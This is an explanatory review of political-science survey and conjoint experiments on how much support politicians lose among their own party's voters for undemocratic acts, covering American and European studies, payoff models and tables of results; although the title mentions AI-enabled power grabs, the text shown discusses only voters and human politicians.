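# Do voters tolerate undemocratic acts by their own party? The experimental evidence and what it implies for AI-enabled power grabs

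## What do experiments on voters and undemocratic politicians try to find out?

Since the late 2010s, political scientists have used survey experiments to measure how much support a politician loses by breaking a democratic rule, and how much of that loss comes from voters of the politician's own party. Respondents read about invented politicians, some of whom propose to ignore a court or close polling stations, and then say whom they would vote for. Researchers adopted this method because the results of ordinary opinion polls had puzzled them.

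Almost everyone who answers a poll says they support democracy. Robert Dahl, the American theorist of democracy, wrote in 1966 that it was nearly impossible to find an American who opposed it, and Graham and Svolik note in *Democracy in America?* (2020) that this remained the conventional wisdom. Milan Svolik, a Yale political scientist and one of the main figures in this research, said in an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), that surveys usually ask people to rate from 1 to 10 how important it is to them to live in a country with a democratic government. In rich democracies, most people answer 8, 9 or 10.

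Yet many of the same people vote for leaders who dismantle democracy. Throughout the 2000s, between 70 and 90 percent of Venezuelans expressed support for democracy in surveys, agreeing, for example, that it is the best system despite its problems. During those years President Hugo Chávez was dismantling Venezuela's democracy. Svolik (2019), in *Polarization versus Democracy*, gives Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey as further examples. All three leaders typically led their main rivals by double digits in elections and polls, and Svolik thinks intimidation and the misuse of state money cannot explain leads that large.

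Svolik proposes that these voters value democracy but give it up for things they value more, and the experiments mainly test that idea. He rejects two other explanations. One is that the voters did not notice what was happening. Against this, the process took years in Hungary and Turkey, and the opposition and the press objected loudly throughout. The other is that the voters never cared much about democracy, but polls show no sign of indifference. His case against the first explanation is weaker, because a voter can hear an accusation and not believe it.

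### Backsliding, and what counts as a violation

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, legislatures or civil liberties by an elected government. Svolik examined 197 cases between 1973 and 2018 in which Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free. Takeovers by elected leaders accounted for 88 of them and military coups for 46. Since the 2000s, such takeovers have made up about four in five democratic breakdowns. *Global Challenges to Democracy*, by Roberts, Bunce and colleagues, describes a dispute among scholars over whether democracy is receding worldwide or has only stopped advancing, and over whether the experts who score countries have become stricter.

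Here, a violation is a single act or proposal that breaks a democratic principle. A candidate who wants fewer polling stations in districts that favor the other party violates electoral fairness. One who says the governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other side violates checks and balances, and one who would prosecute journalists for accusing him of misconduct violates civil liberties. Researchers chose these violations because they are modest compared with a coup. Graham and Svolik wanted proposals that real American politicians of either party might make, and some of their examples would be legal. A politician can usually find a democratic-sounding defense for any one such step, but the harm comes from many steps adding up.

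### Why would a leader obey the rules at all?

A government commands the police and the army, so no higher authority can make it hold an election or leave office after losing one. Theorists call democracy self-enforcing when the people in power keep the rules anyway, because they would lose more than they gained by breaking them. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argued that this loss comes from how citizens react, and that their main difficulty is acting together.

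A game in Fearon's 2006 draft of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* shows why. A ruler divides a country's resources and keeps whatever he does not hand out. Any citizen may protest but loses an amount *c* by doing so, and the ruler falls if at least *k* citizens protest. A citizen who expects nobody else to protest stays at home, because she would lose *c* and change nothing. If everyone reasons this way, the ruler can keep everything, although all the citizens would be better off if enough of them protested. To act together, they need a signal that each of them sees and knows the others see. Elections provide one because everybody knows when the vote is due. If the ruler cancels or blatantly rigs it, the whole population learns at once that it is time to protest. A ruler who expects that response does better to hold the election. The published *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) keeps this argument.

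The threat works only if enough citizens would act on it. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, calls these citizens conditional defenders. They will resist an abuse of power if they expect enough others to join. The paper also describes free-riders, who value democracy but leave its defense to others, and antidemocratic partisans, who tolerate abuses by their own party and resist the other party's attempts to govern. Polarization can turn more people into antidemocratic partisans. It can also stop conditional defenders from resisting, if they suspect that many others have become partisans.

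Weingast and Fearon had in mind resistance by citizens at large, including rebellion. Most of the experiments examine a narrower threat. In Graham and Svolik's version, democracy is self-enforcing when politicians expect that behaving undemocratically would lose them the election because enough of their own supporters would vote for a competitor. Supporters matter because an incumbent (a politician already in office) has few votes to lose among people who oppose him anyway. Voting is also far less risky than protest. Chileans who resisted the 1973 coup risked prison, torture and death, as Svolik points out, whereas a voter facing an elected leader with authoritarian ambitions can, at least early on, vote for someone else.

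That "someone else" is where polarization comes in, and Graham and Svolik have a small model of it. Suppose there is one policy issue, a voter's ideal policy is *x*, and a candidate offers policy *p*. The voter's payoff from that candidate is

−α(*x* − *p*)² − δ*M*

where α is the weight she puts on policy, *M* equals 1 if the candidate has committed a violation and 0 if he has not, and δ is the weight she puts on democracy. She votes for whichever candidate gives her the higher payoff.

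As an invented example, suppose the candidates stand at −1 and +1 and both weights are 1. If neither candidate has committed a violation, everyone to the right of 0 votes for the candidate at +1. If he commits one, he loses the voters between 0 and 0.25, who preferred him only slightly. If the candidates instead stand at −2 and +2, the same violation loses him only the voters between 0 and 0.125. Voters care about democracy as much as before, since δ has not changed, but the alternative has become worse, so they give up more by punishing him. He loses even fewer votes if voters cluster at the two ends of the scale, with few in the middle.

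The polarization in this example is about policy. Political scientists also study affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how they feel towards the other. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A respondent who gives her own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. The two kinds of polarization don't always occur together, since people may agree with their opponents about taxes and still loathe them. Loathing may make voters less willing to cross party lines, much as policy distance does, but that is a conjecture that needs its own test.

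### What a direct question misses

The standard survey question, "is democracy the best system?", will not show whether voters trade democracy for other things they want. One reason is that citizens of democracies learn early that "yes" is the only respectable answer, and they give it.

A deeper problem is that respondents can rate democracy 10 out of 10 without giving anything up, whereas elections usually make voters weigh democracy against other things they want. Svolik's example was Poland in 2019. Supporters of the governing Law and Justice party had seen it try to rewrite the constitution to its own advantage, but they had also seen fast growth and generous welfare programs. The opposition promised to respect democracy but had no such record, so defending democracy meant putting those benefits at risk. Svolik accepts that someone who answers 10 is more committed to democracy than someone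 who answers 2, so the scale roughly ranks people. But it doesn't measure how much they would sacrifice in tax policy, welfare or party loyalty to protect democracy.

A poll that Dahl discussed and Svolik revived shows what happens when a question does touch people's interests. In March 1966 Gallup asked Argentines whether it would be good or bad for the government to ban the Peronists, a popular movement that favored redistribution, from future elections. Educated people generally express more support for democracy, including in Argentina, but the most educated Argentines objected least to the ban. Svolik's explanation is that they were also better off and Peronism threatened their money. He may well be right, but education is correlated with many other things, and a single poll can't separate their effects. To do that, researchers have to control what voters see.

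### How a candidate-choice experiment works

In a candidate-choice experiment, which researchers also call a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented candidates whose features a computer sets at random. Suppose the respondent is a Republican who wants lower taxes, and her screen shows this pair, made up here along the lines of Graham and Svolik's design:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
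|---|---|---|
| Party | Republican | Democrat |
| Age and job | 47, lawyer | 58, teacher |
| State income tax | Cut it for everyone | Raise it on high incomes |
| Marijuana | Keep it illegal | Legalize it |
| Record | Said the Republican governor should ignore rulings by Democratic-appointed judges | Served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule |

Candidate 1 is from the voter's own party (a co-partisan), and Candidate 2 is from another party (an out-partisan). The voter agrees with Candidate 1 on taxes, but he has committed a violation, so she cannot have both the tax cut and respect for the courts.

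The researchers list the features of a candidate and several possible values for each, and a computer picks the values at random. Another respondent might see the same Republican lawyer with the dull line about the committee instead of the one about the judges. Because chance alone decides which candidates have a violation in their profile, candidates with and without one are alike, on average, in age, party, policy and everything else on the list. Any systematic difference in their support must therefore come from the violation, a conclusion the Argentine poll could not support.

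In the usual forced-choice version, the respondent has to pick one of the two candidates. She cannot reject both or stay at home, as a real voter could, and critics of the method have objected to this. The violation is worded neutrally and listed among several ordinary facts. Graham and Svolik, for instance, never used the word "gerrymandering", and they gave candidates without a violation a bland line of similar length so that the undemocratic ones would not stand out. A respondent who does not realize that the study is about democracy has less reason to pretend to be more civic-minded than she is.

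She then repeats the task with new pairs. Graham and Svolik asked each person to make 16 choices. This gives researchers far more data from the same number of people, but 16 answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of 16 people, and the statistical analysis has to account for this.

Researchers usually summarize all these choices with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in a candidate's chance of being chosen when one feature changes and the others vary at random. If candidates with a violation win 45 percent of their contests and those without one win 55 percent, the AMCE of a violation is −10 percentage points.

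A small group with strong feelings and a large group with mild ones can produce the same average, so that number does not mean that 10 percent of people put democracy first. It also depends on which pairs of candidates respondents see. Random draws produce many pairs in which both candidates belong to the same party, so rejecting the violator involves no disloyalty, and many combinations of party and policy that voters seldom meet. An AMCE averaged over all these pairs may therefore reveal little about how partisans choose when they must cross party lines to reject a violator.

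To learn about this voter, researchers look only at contests between a co-partisan and an out-partisan, and compare the co-partisan's support with and without a violation. Suppose 60 of every 100 respondents choose their own party's candidate when neither candidate has committed a violation, and 54 do when their own candidate has. The punishment, meaning the loss of support that the violation causes, is 6 percentage points. It is also 10 percent of his supporters, since he lost 6 of the original 60. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds more severe. He still keeps a majority of these respondents. Under the self-enforcing theory, deterrence requires defeat or at least a serious risk of it, so an experiment can detect a real punishment that is too small to deter anyone.

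### Vignette experiments

The other common design is the vignette experiment, in which each respondent reads a short account of one politician or event, and the researchers vary one or two details between groups. Half the sample might read that a governor of their own party has refused to obey a court order, while the other half reads the same about a governor of the opposing party. Everyone then rates the governor's conduct or says how likely they would be to vote for him. If the first group is more lenient, the difference measures a partisan double standard.

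A vignette can include details that a table of features cannot, such as the politician's excuse, a judge's reaction, or the name of a real officeholder. But the violation is also the most conspicuous detail, so respondents can more easily guess what the researchers are studying. Vignettes also often leave out a rival candidate. A respondent may condemn the governor as strongly as the scale allows and still intend to vote for him, because nobody has asked her to consider who would replace him. Disapproval in a vignette is therefore weaker evidence that voters would defect, withdrawing support from a candidate they would otherwise have chosen, than a vote for his opponent in a candidate-choice experiment.

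## How often do American voters abandon their own candidate over an undemocratic act?

In August and September 2018, Graham and Svolik asked 1,691 American voters to choose between invented candidates for a state legislature. Across 21,604 choices, violating a democratic principle lowered a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 percentage points on average. The loss was 8.3 points when respondents could reject a violator from their own party only by voting for the other party, and 3.5 points in the pairings that most resembled real American elections.

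### How the experiment ran

The respondents took two surveys. In the first, they rated 16 policy positions on income tax, school funding, immigration and marijuana from 0 to 100, so the researchers knew which platforms each person liked. They also judged whether various political practices were democratic, and the vast majority recognized that the violations used in the second survey were undemocratic. In that survey, one to three weeks later, they chose one candidate from each of 16 pairs.

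Lucid, a company that recruits survey respondents from many websites, supplied the sample, and the researchers weighted the answers to match census figures. The *Appendix* by Graham and Svolik (2019) shows that only about 57 percent of the 2,970 people invited to the second survey completed it. Those who dropped out may have cared less about politics, and weights based on the census cannot correct for that.

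Most of the results come from 11 of the 16 choices. In four of these, both candidates' records included a neutral item, such as serving on the state's Board of Elections, working on a plan to reorganize legislative committees, or proposing changes to the record-keeping laws. In the other seven, one candidate had a neutral item and the other had a violation instead. None of the neutral items had a detectable effect on the vote, so candidates with those items are a fair baseline.

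### Who should defect, according to the model

Graham and Svolik's payoff formula, with its weights α on policy and δ on democracy, also gives the exact point at which voters start to defect. Suppose candidate 1, with platform *p*₁, stands to the right of candidate 2, with platform *p*₂, and only candidate 1 has committed a violation. A voter whose ideal policy is *x* still prefers candidate 1 if

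−α(*x* − *p*₁)² − δ ≥ −α(*x* − *p*₂)²

When we multiply out the squares, the *x*² terms cancel, and the condition becomes

*x* ≥ (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 + δ / [2α(*p*₁ − *p*₂)]

The first term is the midpoint between the platforms, where the electorate would divide if neither candidate had committed a violation. The second term is how far the violation pushes the dividing line towards the violator. Everyone between the midpoint and the new line defects.

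Suppose voters' ideal policies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the platforms are at 0.8 and 0.2, α = 1 and δ = 0.12. Without a violation, the cutoff is 0.5 and each candidate gets half the vote. If the candidate at 0.8 commits a violation, the cutoff moves by 0.12/(2 × 0.6) = 0.1, to 0.6. He loses the voters between 0.5 and 0.6, and his vote share falls from 50 to 40 percent. Voters at 0.55 and 0.7 dislike the violation equally, but the voter at 0.55 defects because she was nearly indifferent between the two policies, while the voter at 0.7 stays because the other candidate's policy is too far from hers.

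If the platforms are further apart, at 0.9 and 0.1, the cutoff moves by only 0.12/(2 × 0.8) = 0.075, and the violator loses 7.5 points instead of 10. Stronger feelings about policy also reduce his loss. With the original platforms and α = 2, he would lose 5 points.

In the original example, voters between 0.4 and 0.6 choose whichever candidate has not acted undemocratically, even if they prefer his opponent's policies. Graham and Svolik call them "democracy first" voters, which is a little misleading because everyone in the model gives democracy the same weight δ. These voters differ from the rest only in being near the middle, where they give up little on policy by voting against a violator.

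A voter who agrees with one candidate on taxes and with his rival on immigration is easy to win over, because the two differences partly cancel. If she agrees with the same candidate on both issues, she has more to lose by deserting him. A party system that sorts people into the same camps on every issue therefore protects candidates who act undemocratically, even if nobody's views have become more extreme.

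Real choices are less exact than this, so Graham and Svolik add a random term to the payoff. A voter then has some probability of choosing each candidate, which they can estimate with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Defection is most likely among people who would otherwise have narrowly chosen the violator. In the worked example, it peaks at 0.55.

Respondents mostly behaved as the model implies. When two candidates had the same policies, or differences that canceled out, 15.9 percent of respondents defected from the violator. About 12 percent did when the policy difference was moderate, and when it was greatest the estimate was close to zero but very imprecise. The researchers also reweighted the data to imitate different electorates. A violator would lose 12.9 points in an electorate made up only of people who saw little policy difference between the candidates,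 and 3.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −4.1 to 11.1) in one made up only of people with the strongest policy preferences.

### The overall loss, and the loss among co-partisans

Across all contests, a candidate with a neutral record won 50.0 percent of the vote against a neutral rival, as expected when the candidates' traits are assigned at random. With a violation, he won 38.3 percent. The 11.7-point difference (confidence interval 10.0 to 13.5) shows that Americans clearly do punish violations, and it amounts to 23 percent of the votes he would otherwise have had. But this average includes the many contests between two candidates of the same party.

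When a Democrat faced a Republican and neither had committed an undemocratic act, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate had committed one, 54.8 percent did. The candidate therefore lost 8.3 percentage points of the vote (interval 5.0 to 11.6), or 13.1 percent of their supporters, while about seven in eight supporters stayed.

The starting figure of 63.1 percent is low for partisans because the experiment assigned the candidates' platforms at random. A Democratic candidate might want to abolish the state income tax and have the local police hunt for illegal immigrants. Many respondents therefore disagreed with their own party's candidate and had a reason not to vote for him before they read about any violation.

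Voting differed greatly depending on how strongly people identified with their party. The table, based on figures in Graham and Svolik's appendix, shows the percentage of each group that voted for its own party's candidate against the other party's.

| Respondents | Own candidate has a neutral record | Own candidate has committed a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrats | 66.5 | 59.6 |
| Democrats | 55.5 | 51.3 |
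| Independents who lean Democratic | 57.1 | 44.4 |
| Independents who lean Republican | 57.7 | 47.4 |
| Republicans | 59.9 | 46.5 |
| Strong Republicans | 71.2 | 65.1 |

Leaners in both parties defected in large enough numbers to defeat the violator. Strong partisans gave him a comfortable majority, partly because they started out so loyal. They also appear to have punished him less, by 6.6 points on average, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Graham and Svolik estimated that punishment falls as partisanship gets stronger, as expected, but the confidence interval included zero.

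The researchers also used the regression to estimate that democracy got 18 percent of the weight in voters' choices, compared with 33 percent for social policy, 27 percent for economic policy and 22 percent for party. An undemocratic act lost a candidate about four-fifths as many votes as belonging to the other party did. If two candidates had equally good policies, a typical respondent would therefore narrowly choose an undemocratic candidate from their own party over one from the other party who had done nothing undemocratic.

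### What happens in realistic contests

Graham and Svolik's experiment assigned candidates' platforms at random, which produced some pairings that are unlikely in real contests between Democrats and Republicans. At the end of their article, they discard the least realistic pairings step by step and recalculate the loss, this time among all respondents and not only the violator's co-partisans.

| Contests that remain | Loss in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
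|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| A Democrat against a Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| The same, with different platforms | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| The same, with the Republican to the right on both issues | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

The decline fits the model. When each candidate holds his party's usual views, most respondents prefer one candidate on all three of party, economic policy and social policy, and one undemocratic act rarely outweighs that combined preference.

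The last figure is usually read with too little caution. Its interval runs from no punishment to nearly the average punishment across all contests. Platforms were assigned at random, so the Republican is to the right of the Democrat on both issues in only about one in seven contests between the parties, and the estimate rests on that small part of the data. The trend down the table is more informative than the exact figure in the last row.

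If 3.5 points is right, though, and the defectors vote for the opponent, a candidate who was ahead by 52 to 48 loses by 48.5 to 51.5, while one who was ahead by 54 to 46 still wins by 50.5 to 49.5. Each defector takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the violation changes the result only if the candidate's lead was smaller than about 7 points. Winning margins were that small in 5.1 percent of House districts in 2016 and 15.2 percent in 2018. Graham and Svolik conclude that in the vast majority of districts, a candidate of the stronger party could openly commit one of these violations and still win.

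If the defectors stayed home instead of switching sides, the violation would reduce the candidate's margin by half as much. The candidate with a 52–48 lead would still win, by 48.5 to 48. Respondents also said whether they would vote, and those who most strongly preferred the undemocratic candidate were more likely to say they would abstain. The main figures don't account for abstention because they come from the forced choice between candidates.

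The estimate for House districts also assumes that voters would react to a member of Congress they know the way they reacted to an invented state legislator. Graham and Svolik looked for supporting evidence in Montana's 2017 congressional election, but their figures for safe seats come from the survey. If the true loss were 9.5 points, the top of the interval, a violation could overturn a lead of up to 19 points, and far fewer seats would be safe.

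### Which violations cost most

Candidates lost votes for each of the seven violations. The figures below, from Graham and Svolik's appendix, are average marginal component effects across contests between candidates of the same party and of different parties.

| In the candidate's record | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Said his party's governor should prosecute journalists who accuse the governor of misconduct and won't name their sources | 16.1 |
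| Said his party's governor should ignore unfavorable rulings by judges whom the other party appointed | 14.1 |
| Supported cutting polling stations in areas that favor the other party | 12.8 |
| Supported new district boundaries that give his party 10 extra seats despite a decline in the polls | 12.5 |
| Supported new district boundaries that give his party 2 extra seats despite a decline in the polls | 10.6 |
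| Said his party's governor should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators don't cooperate | 10.5 |
| Said his party's governor should ban rallies by far-left or far-right groups in the state capital | 10.2 |
| *For comparison:* reports of several extramarital affairs | 17 |
| *For comparison:* a conviction for underpaying federal income tax | 21.1 |

Most of the undemocratic acts in the survey have close parallels in American politics. Martin O'Malley, a Democratic governor of Maryland, admitted that he had hoped to take a congressional seat from the Republicans when the state redrew its districts in 2011. Paul LePage, the Republican governor of Maine, refused to carry out an expansion of public health insurance that voters had approved, and boasted on the radio that he would go to jail before he put the state into debt. Voters punished the prosecution of journalists most,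 but it was also the violation they were least likely to have seen, since Graham and Svolik knew of no recent American case as flagrant as the one in their survey.

The size of the violation seems to have mattered little. Candidates lost about two points more for taking ten extra seats than for taking two. Severity may matter more when violations differ more than the ones on this list.

Voters minded tax offenses and affairs more than any violation of democratic principles, which looks bad for democracy. But the tax offender had been convicted, while the undemocratic candidates had mostly just said or supported something, often about what a governor should do, and voters could hope that nothing would come of it. A fairer test would compare a tax conviction with a court's finding that the candidate had broken an election law.

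Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly to most of the acts on the list. The largest gap was over banning rallies, where Democrats chose a candidate who wanted a ban 43.5 percent of the time and Republicans 35.8 percent.

### The partisan double standard

Respondents punished a violation more harshly when the other party's candidate committed it. That candidate won 37.0 percent of respondents without a violation and 24.4 percent with one, a loss of 12.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a co-partisan. The gap is much wider as a share of each candidate's supporters, with the out-partisan losing 34.1 percent and the co-partisan 13.1 percent.

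Some of that gap could arise without any bias. People who cross party lines often do so by a narrow margin, so a violation of any kind can easily send them back. To separate bias from weak attachment, Graham and Svolik add a term to the payoff:

−α(*x* − *p*)² − δ(1 − π*I*)*M*

As before, *M* is 1 for a candidate with a violation and 0 for one without. The new *I* is 1 if the candidate belongs to the voter's party and 0 if he does not. A violation therefore costs an out-partisan δ in the voter's eyes and costs a co-partisan δ(1 − π), which gives

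π = 1 − (penalty for a co-partisan) / (penalty for an out-partisan)

π would be 0 if voters applied one standard to everyone, and 1 if they objected only to the other party's violations. The estimate is 0.484 (interval 0.358 to 0.605), so voters gave a violation by their own side about half the usual weight. In the worked example with platforms at 0.8 and 0.2, suppose everyone to the right of 0.5 belongs to the violator's party. With π = 0.484, the cutoff would move to about 0.552 instead of 0.6, and the violator would lose 5.2 points instead of 10.

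Strategy may explain part of this leniency in general elections, since punishing a co-partisan helps the other party win. But the double standard remained when the experiment paired two candidates from the same party, as in a primary, where the winner's party is already certain. A Democrat with a violation who ran against a clean Democrat won 43.8 percent of strong Democrats but only 31.5 percent of strong Republicans. A Republican with a violation who ran against a clean Republican won 41.1 percent of strong Republicans and 34.5 percent of strong Democrats.

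This weakens the hope that primaries will stop undemocratic candidates. Violators lost slightly more in contests within a party (13.3 points) than in contests between parties (10.4 points). But as Graham and Svolik point out, most states don't let voters take part in the other party's primary, so the people who would punish a violator most severely can't vote in that violator's primary. They may be slightly too pessimistic, since even strong partisans, given two candidates from their own party, preferred the one who wasn't a violator, by 56 to 44 among Democrats and 59 to 41 among Republicans. However, a violator in office usually begins a real primary well ahead of any challenger, whereas the candidates in the experiment began level.

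### What other American experiments found

In *Who will defend democracy?* (2022), Carey, Clayton and colleagues ran a candidate-choice experiment with ordinary citizens and large campaign donors. Donors are worth studying separately because a party's candidates depend on their money, which they could withdraw long before an election. According to the 2020 preprint, both citizens and donors punished candidates of either party who endorsed undemocratic acts.

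The exception was support for voter identification laws that threaten access to the vote. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to it, and the split was especially wide among donors. An earlier survey of ordinary voters by the same team, Bright Line Watch, found a similar pattern, according to the University of Rochester. Voters of both parties valued judicial independence and neutral investigations but disagreed strongly about voting rights.

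Carey and colleagues agree with Graham and Svolik that citizens of both parties punish violations. They differ on whether the parties punish the same ones, probably because they tested different violations. Graham and Svolik used only acts that either party might plausibly commit. Carey and colleagues included voter identification laws, which the parties already disputed. The number of states with strict laws had risen from none in 2004 to 11 in 2016. If an experiment records only the vote of a Republican who supports such a law, researchers can't know whether he is forgiving a violation that suits his party or sincerely thinks that the law prevents fraud and violates nothing.

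In *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help* (2025), Tomz and Weeks studied a different kind of violation. In 2023 they ran several experiments within a nationally representative survey. Respondents read about a presidential candidate who had asked a foreign country for help winning the election, such as an endorsement, political advertisements or an investigation of his opponent. The researchers varied the country and whether the candidate offered something in return, and in some versions added a defense by party leaders or doubts about whether the request had happened. They compared support for him with support for the same candidate when the text mentioned no request.

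Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans still preferred their party's candidate when they knew for certain that he had asked for foreign help. These percentages measure the support he kept, so they can't be compared directly with Graham and Svolik's 13.1 percent, which is the share of supporters a candidate lost. Some of the remaining 27 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans would not have backed their party's candidate anyway, so the request itself lost him less support than that.

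Voters punished candidates less for approaching an ally such as Canada than for approaching China or Russia, and less for making a plain request than for offering policy favors in return. Excuses from party leaders and doubts about the facts also softened the punishment. Graham and Svolik's tables of candidate features include no such excuses or doubts. A real politician nearly always has allies who defend him, so experiments that leave out these defenses may overstate how much support he would lose.

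Tomz and Weeks also found a double standard, with respondents judging the other party's candidate much more harshly than their own. But a candidate who acted undemocratically lost hardly any votes from members of the other party, because they were not going to vote for him anyway. He lost votes from swing voters and some of his own partisans. In Graham and Svolik's data, candidates had many votes to lose among the other party's members, because the randomly assigned platforms had drawn 37 percent of respondents to the other party's candidate. Tomz and Weeks's contests are closer to a real presidential election in this respect.

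Graham and Svolik stress that most seats are safe, while Tomz and Weeks think that a small group of defectors could decide a close election and so discourage candidates from seeking foreign help. These views are compatible, because losing a few points can defeat a candidate in a close presidential race but not one in a safe district. The defectors' reasons were not purely about democracy, since they thought a candidate who sought foreign help was less ethical, less competent and further from their own policy views.

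The findings that conflict most clearly with the double standard come from research on political retribution, the use of official powers to punish people. In Northwestern University's *Study finds retribution doesn't pay, even with partisan voters* (2025), one of the researchers, McGrath, said that neither Democrats nor Republicans were willing to excuse members of their own party. Some evidence even suggested that voters reacted more negatively when the official was from their own party. Evan Myers, the lead author, had expected partisans to approve of almost anything their own side did.

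McGrath added that the team could not say how large the effect would be in the real world, so the finding is about whether voters object, not how many seats would change hands. Still, it does not fit an estimate that voters halve the penalty for their own party. One possible reason is that retribution offers ordinary partisans very little. Closing the other side's polling stations helps a party win, and ignoring a hostile court can save its policies, but a personal vendetta mainly serves the official. Testing this conjecture would require an experiment that shows the same voters both kinds of act and varies how much their party gains.

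## Do voters in other countries behave the same way?

Researchers have run similar experiments in more than a dozen other countries, and the basic result holds in most of them. Candidates lose votes for acting undemocratically, but usually fewer than they gain from belonging to the voter's party. Researchers disagree about whether this means partisans forgive their own side.

### Seven European countries

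In October and November 2021, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 10,001 people online in Estonia, Germany, Poland, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and Ukraine. Svolik designed the survey with three researchers at the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the Social Democrats. *How democratically elected politicians get away with autocratizing their country* (Avramovska, Lutz and colleagues) contains the full results, and *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues, 2023) is a shorter article by the same team.

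Each respondent made 20 choices between pairs of invented candidates for the national parliament. Each four-line profile gave the candidate's party, two policy positions, and either a neutral position or a violation. The violations imitated what European politicians had done or tried to do, such as disciplining judges who criticize the government or steering infrastructure money to districts that voted for the ruling party.

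A violation reduced a candidate's support by 7.8 percentage points on average, compared with 11.7 in Graham and Svolik's American experiment. Svolik and colleagues describe this as roughly one in seven supporters defecting, although 7.8 out of 50 is closer to one in six. The smaller drop doesn't show that Europeans care less about democracy than Americans do, because the experiments tested different violations. For example, only the American one included redrawing electoral districts, and only the European one included encouraging violence. The European respondents had also rated statements that mirrored the violations at the start of the same survey, whereas Graham and Svolik waited at least a week between the two steps. Rating the statements first may have put democracy on the Europeans' minds and led them to punish violations more heavily.

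The table shows Avramovska and colleagues' results for each country in percentage points of the vote.

| Country | Loss from a violation | Gain from belonging to the respondent's party | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | −10.0 | +21.5 | +11.5 |
| Poland | −9.2 | +29.1 | +19.9 |
| Serbia | −7.9 | +23.5 | +15.6 |
| Estonia | −7.8 | +23.7 | +15.9 |
| Germany | −7.5 | +22.9 | +15.4 |
| Ukraine | −7.1 | +25.1 | +18.0 |
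| Spain | −5.9 | +27.6 | +21.7 |

The researchers were surprised that Poland came second even though its government had been attacking the courts for years, and that Spain, an established democracy, came last.

The last column is the sum of the other two, and it shows that the right party label gains a candidate between two and five times as many votes as a violation loses him. Avramovska and colleagues conclude from it that voters are partisans first and that most of them forgive violations by their own party. But a voter might resent a violation by her own party's candidate as much as anyone else's and still vote for him because she likes the alternatives even less, which would produce the same numbers as forgiveness. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether a violation drives away fewer voters when the candidate belongs to their own party.

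### Do party, policy and competence soften the punishment?

The Danish political scientist Kristian Frederiksen made that comparison in autumn 2020, in a candidate-choice experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea. He published the part about competence in 2022 and summarized the whole project in his dissertation, Frederiksen (2023), *Support and Opposition to Undemocratic Politicians*. He expected voters to tolerate violations by competent candidates, because earlier research had suggested that voters put up with bad behavior from politicians who deliver material benefits.

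We can write the test as

support = *a* + *bM* + *cC* + *d*(*M* × *C*)

where *M* is 1 if the candidate has committed a violation and *C* is 1 if he is competent. The cost of a violation is *b*, which is negative, and the benefit of competence is *c*. If voters went easier on competent violators, *d* would be positive, because a violation would then cost a competent candidate less than an incompetent one.

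Suppose, using invented numbers, that a competent candidate without a violation has 60 percent support, an incompetent one has 45 percent, and a violation lowers either candidate's support by 10 points. The competent candidate who commits a violation then has 50 percent and still beats an incompetent candidate who doesn't, because his 15-point advantage from competence is larger than the 10 points he loses.

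Frederiksen found that competence, shared party and agreement on policy each raised a candidate's support, but none stopped respondents from punishing a violation. This conflicts with Graham and Svolik's estimate that Americans give a violation by their own side about half the usual weight. The conflict is smaller than that estimate suggests, because in their data violators from the respondent's own party lost only about 4 points less than violators from the other party.

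Frederiksen says he partly challenges the dominant view that partisanship makes voters tolerate violations. He counts Graham and Svolik among its supporters, along with Gidengil, Stolle and Bergeron-Boutin, who wrote the 2022 comparative study *The Partisan Nature of Support for Democratic Backsliding*. The dispute matters in practice because a more attractive opponent could win over some partisans if they still hold a violation against their candidate, but would find this harder if they had excused it.

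### Do voters protect elections more than courts?

In the seven European countries, violations of electoral fairness reduced a candidate's support by 9.8 points on average, violations of civil liberties by 7.1, and violations of checks and balances by 6.8. Avramovska and colleagues infer that voters value fair elections most, but respondents may have been reacting to the violence in one of the two electoral violations more than to the threat to elections. Encouraging supporters to disrupt opponents' rallies violently reduced support by 12.2 points, the most of any violation. The other electoral violation, partisan use of infrastructure money, reduced it by 7.3, about the same as a typical violation of civil liberties. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, Americans punished candidates more for prosecuting journalists and ignoring judges than for closing polling stations.

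The better evidence that people put elections first comes from experiments without candidates. *Citizen Support for Democracy and Undemocratic Practices* (Bordeleau 2025) tested whether Australians, Canadians and Britons would trade any of five aspects of democracy for a stronger economy and less crime. They were least willing to compromise on elections and political rights, and more willing to give up the mechanisms that hold a government accountable. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes* reports an experiment in which people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States chose between imaginary countries. They prioritized safety and free and fair elections over civil liberties and checks and balances, though many would still have given up elections to avoid some bad outcomes. Neither experiment asked people to abandon a party, so the results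 show what people value rather than how they would vote. They do suggest that a leader who weakens courts and watchdogs but keeps holding elections would meet less resistance than one who cancels elections.

Voters may become more alert to violations they have already seen. Passing laws without parliamentary debate reduced a candidate's support by 14.5 points in Poland and 9.7 in Serbia, but only 3.3 in Germany and 2.5 in Spain. Fast-track laws had been a pressing issue in Poland and Serbia, and Avramovska and colleagues think voters there may have learned from this to recognize the practice as undemocratic.

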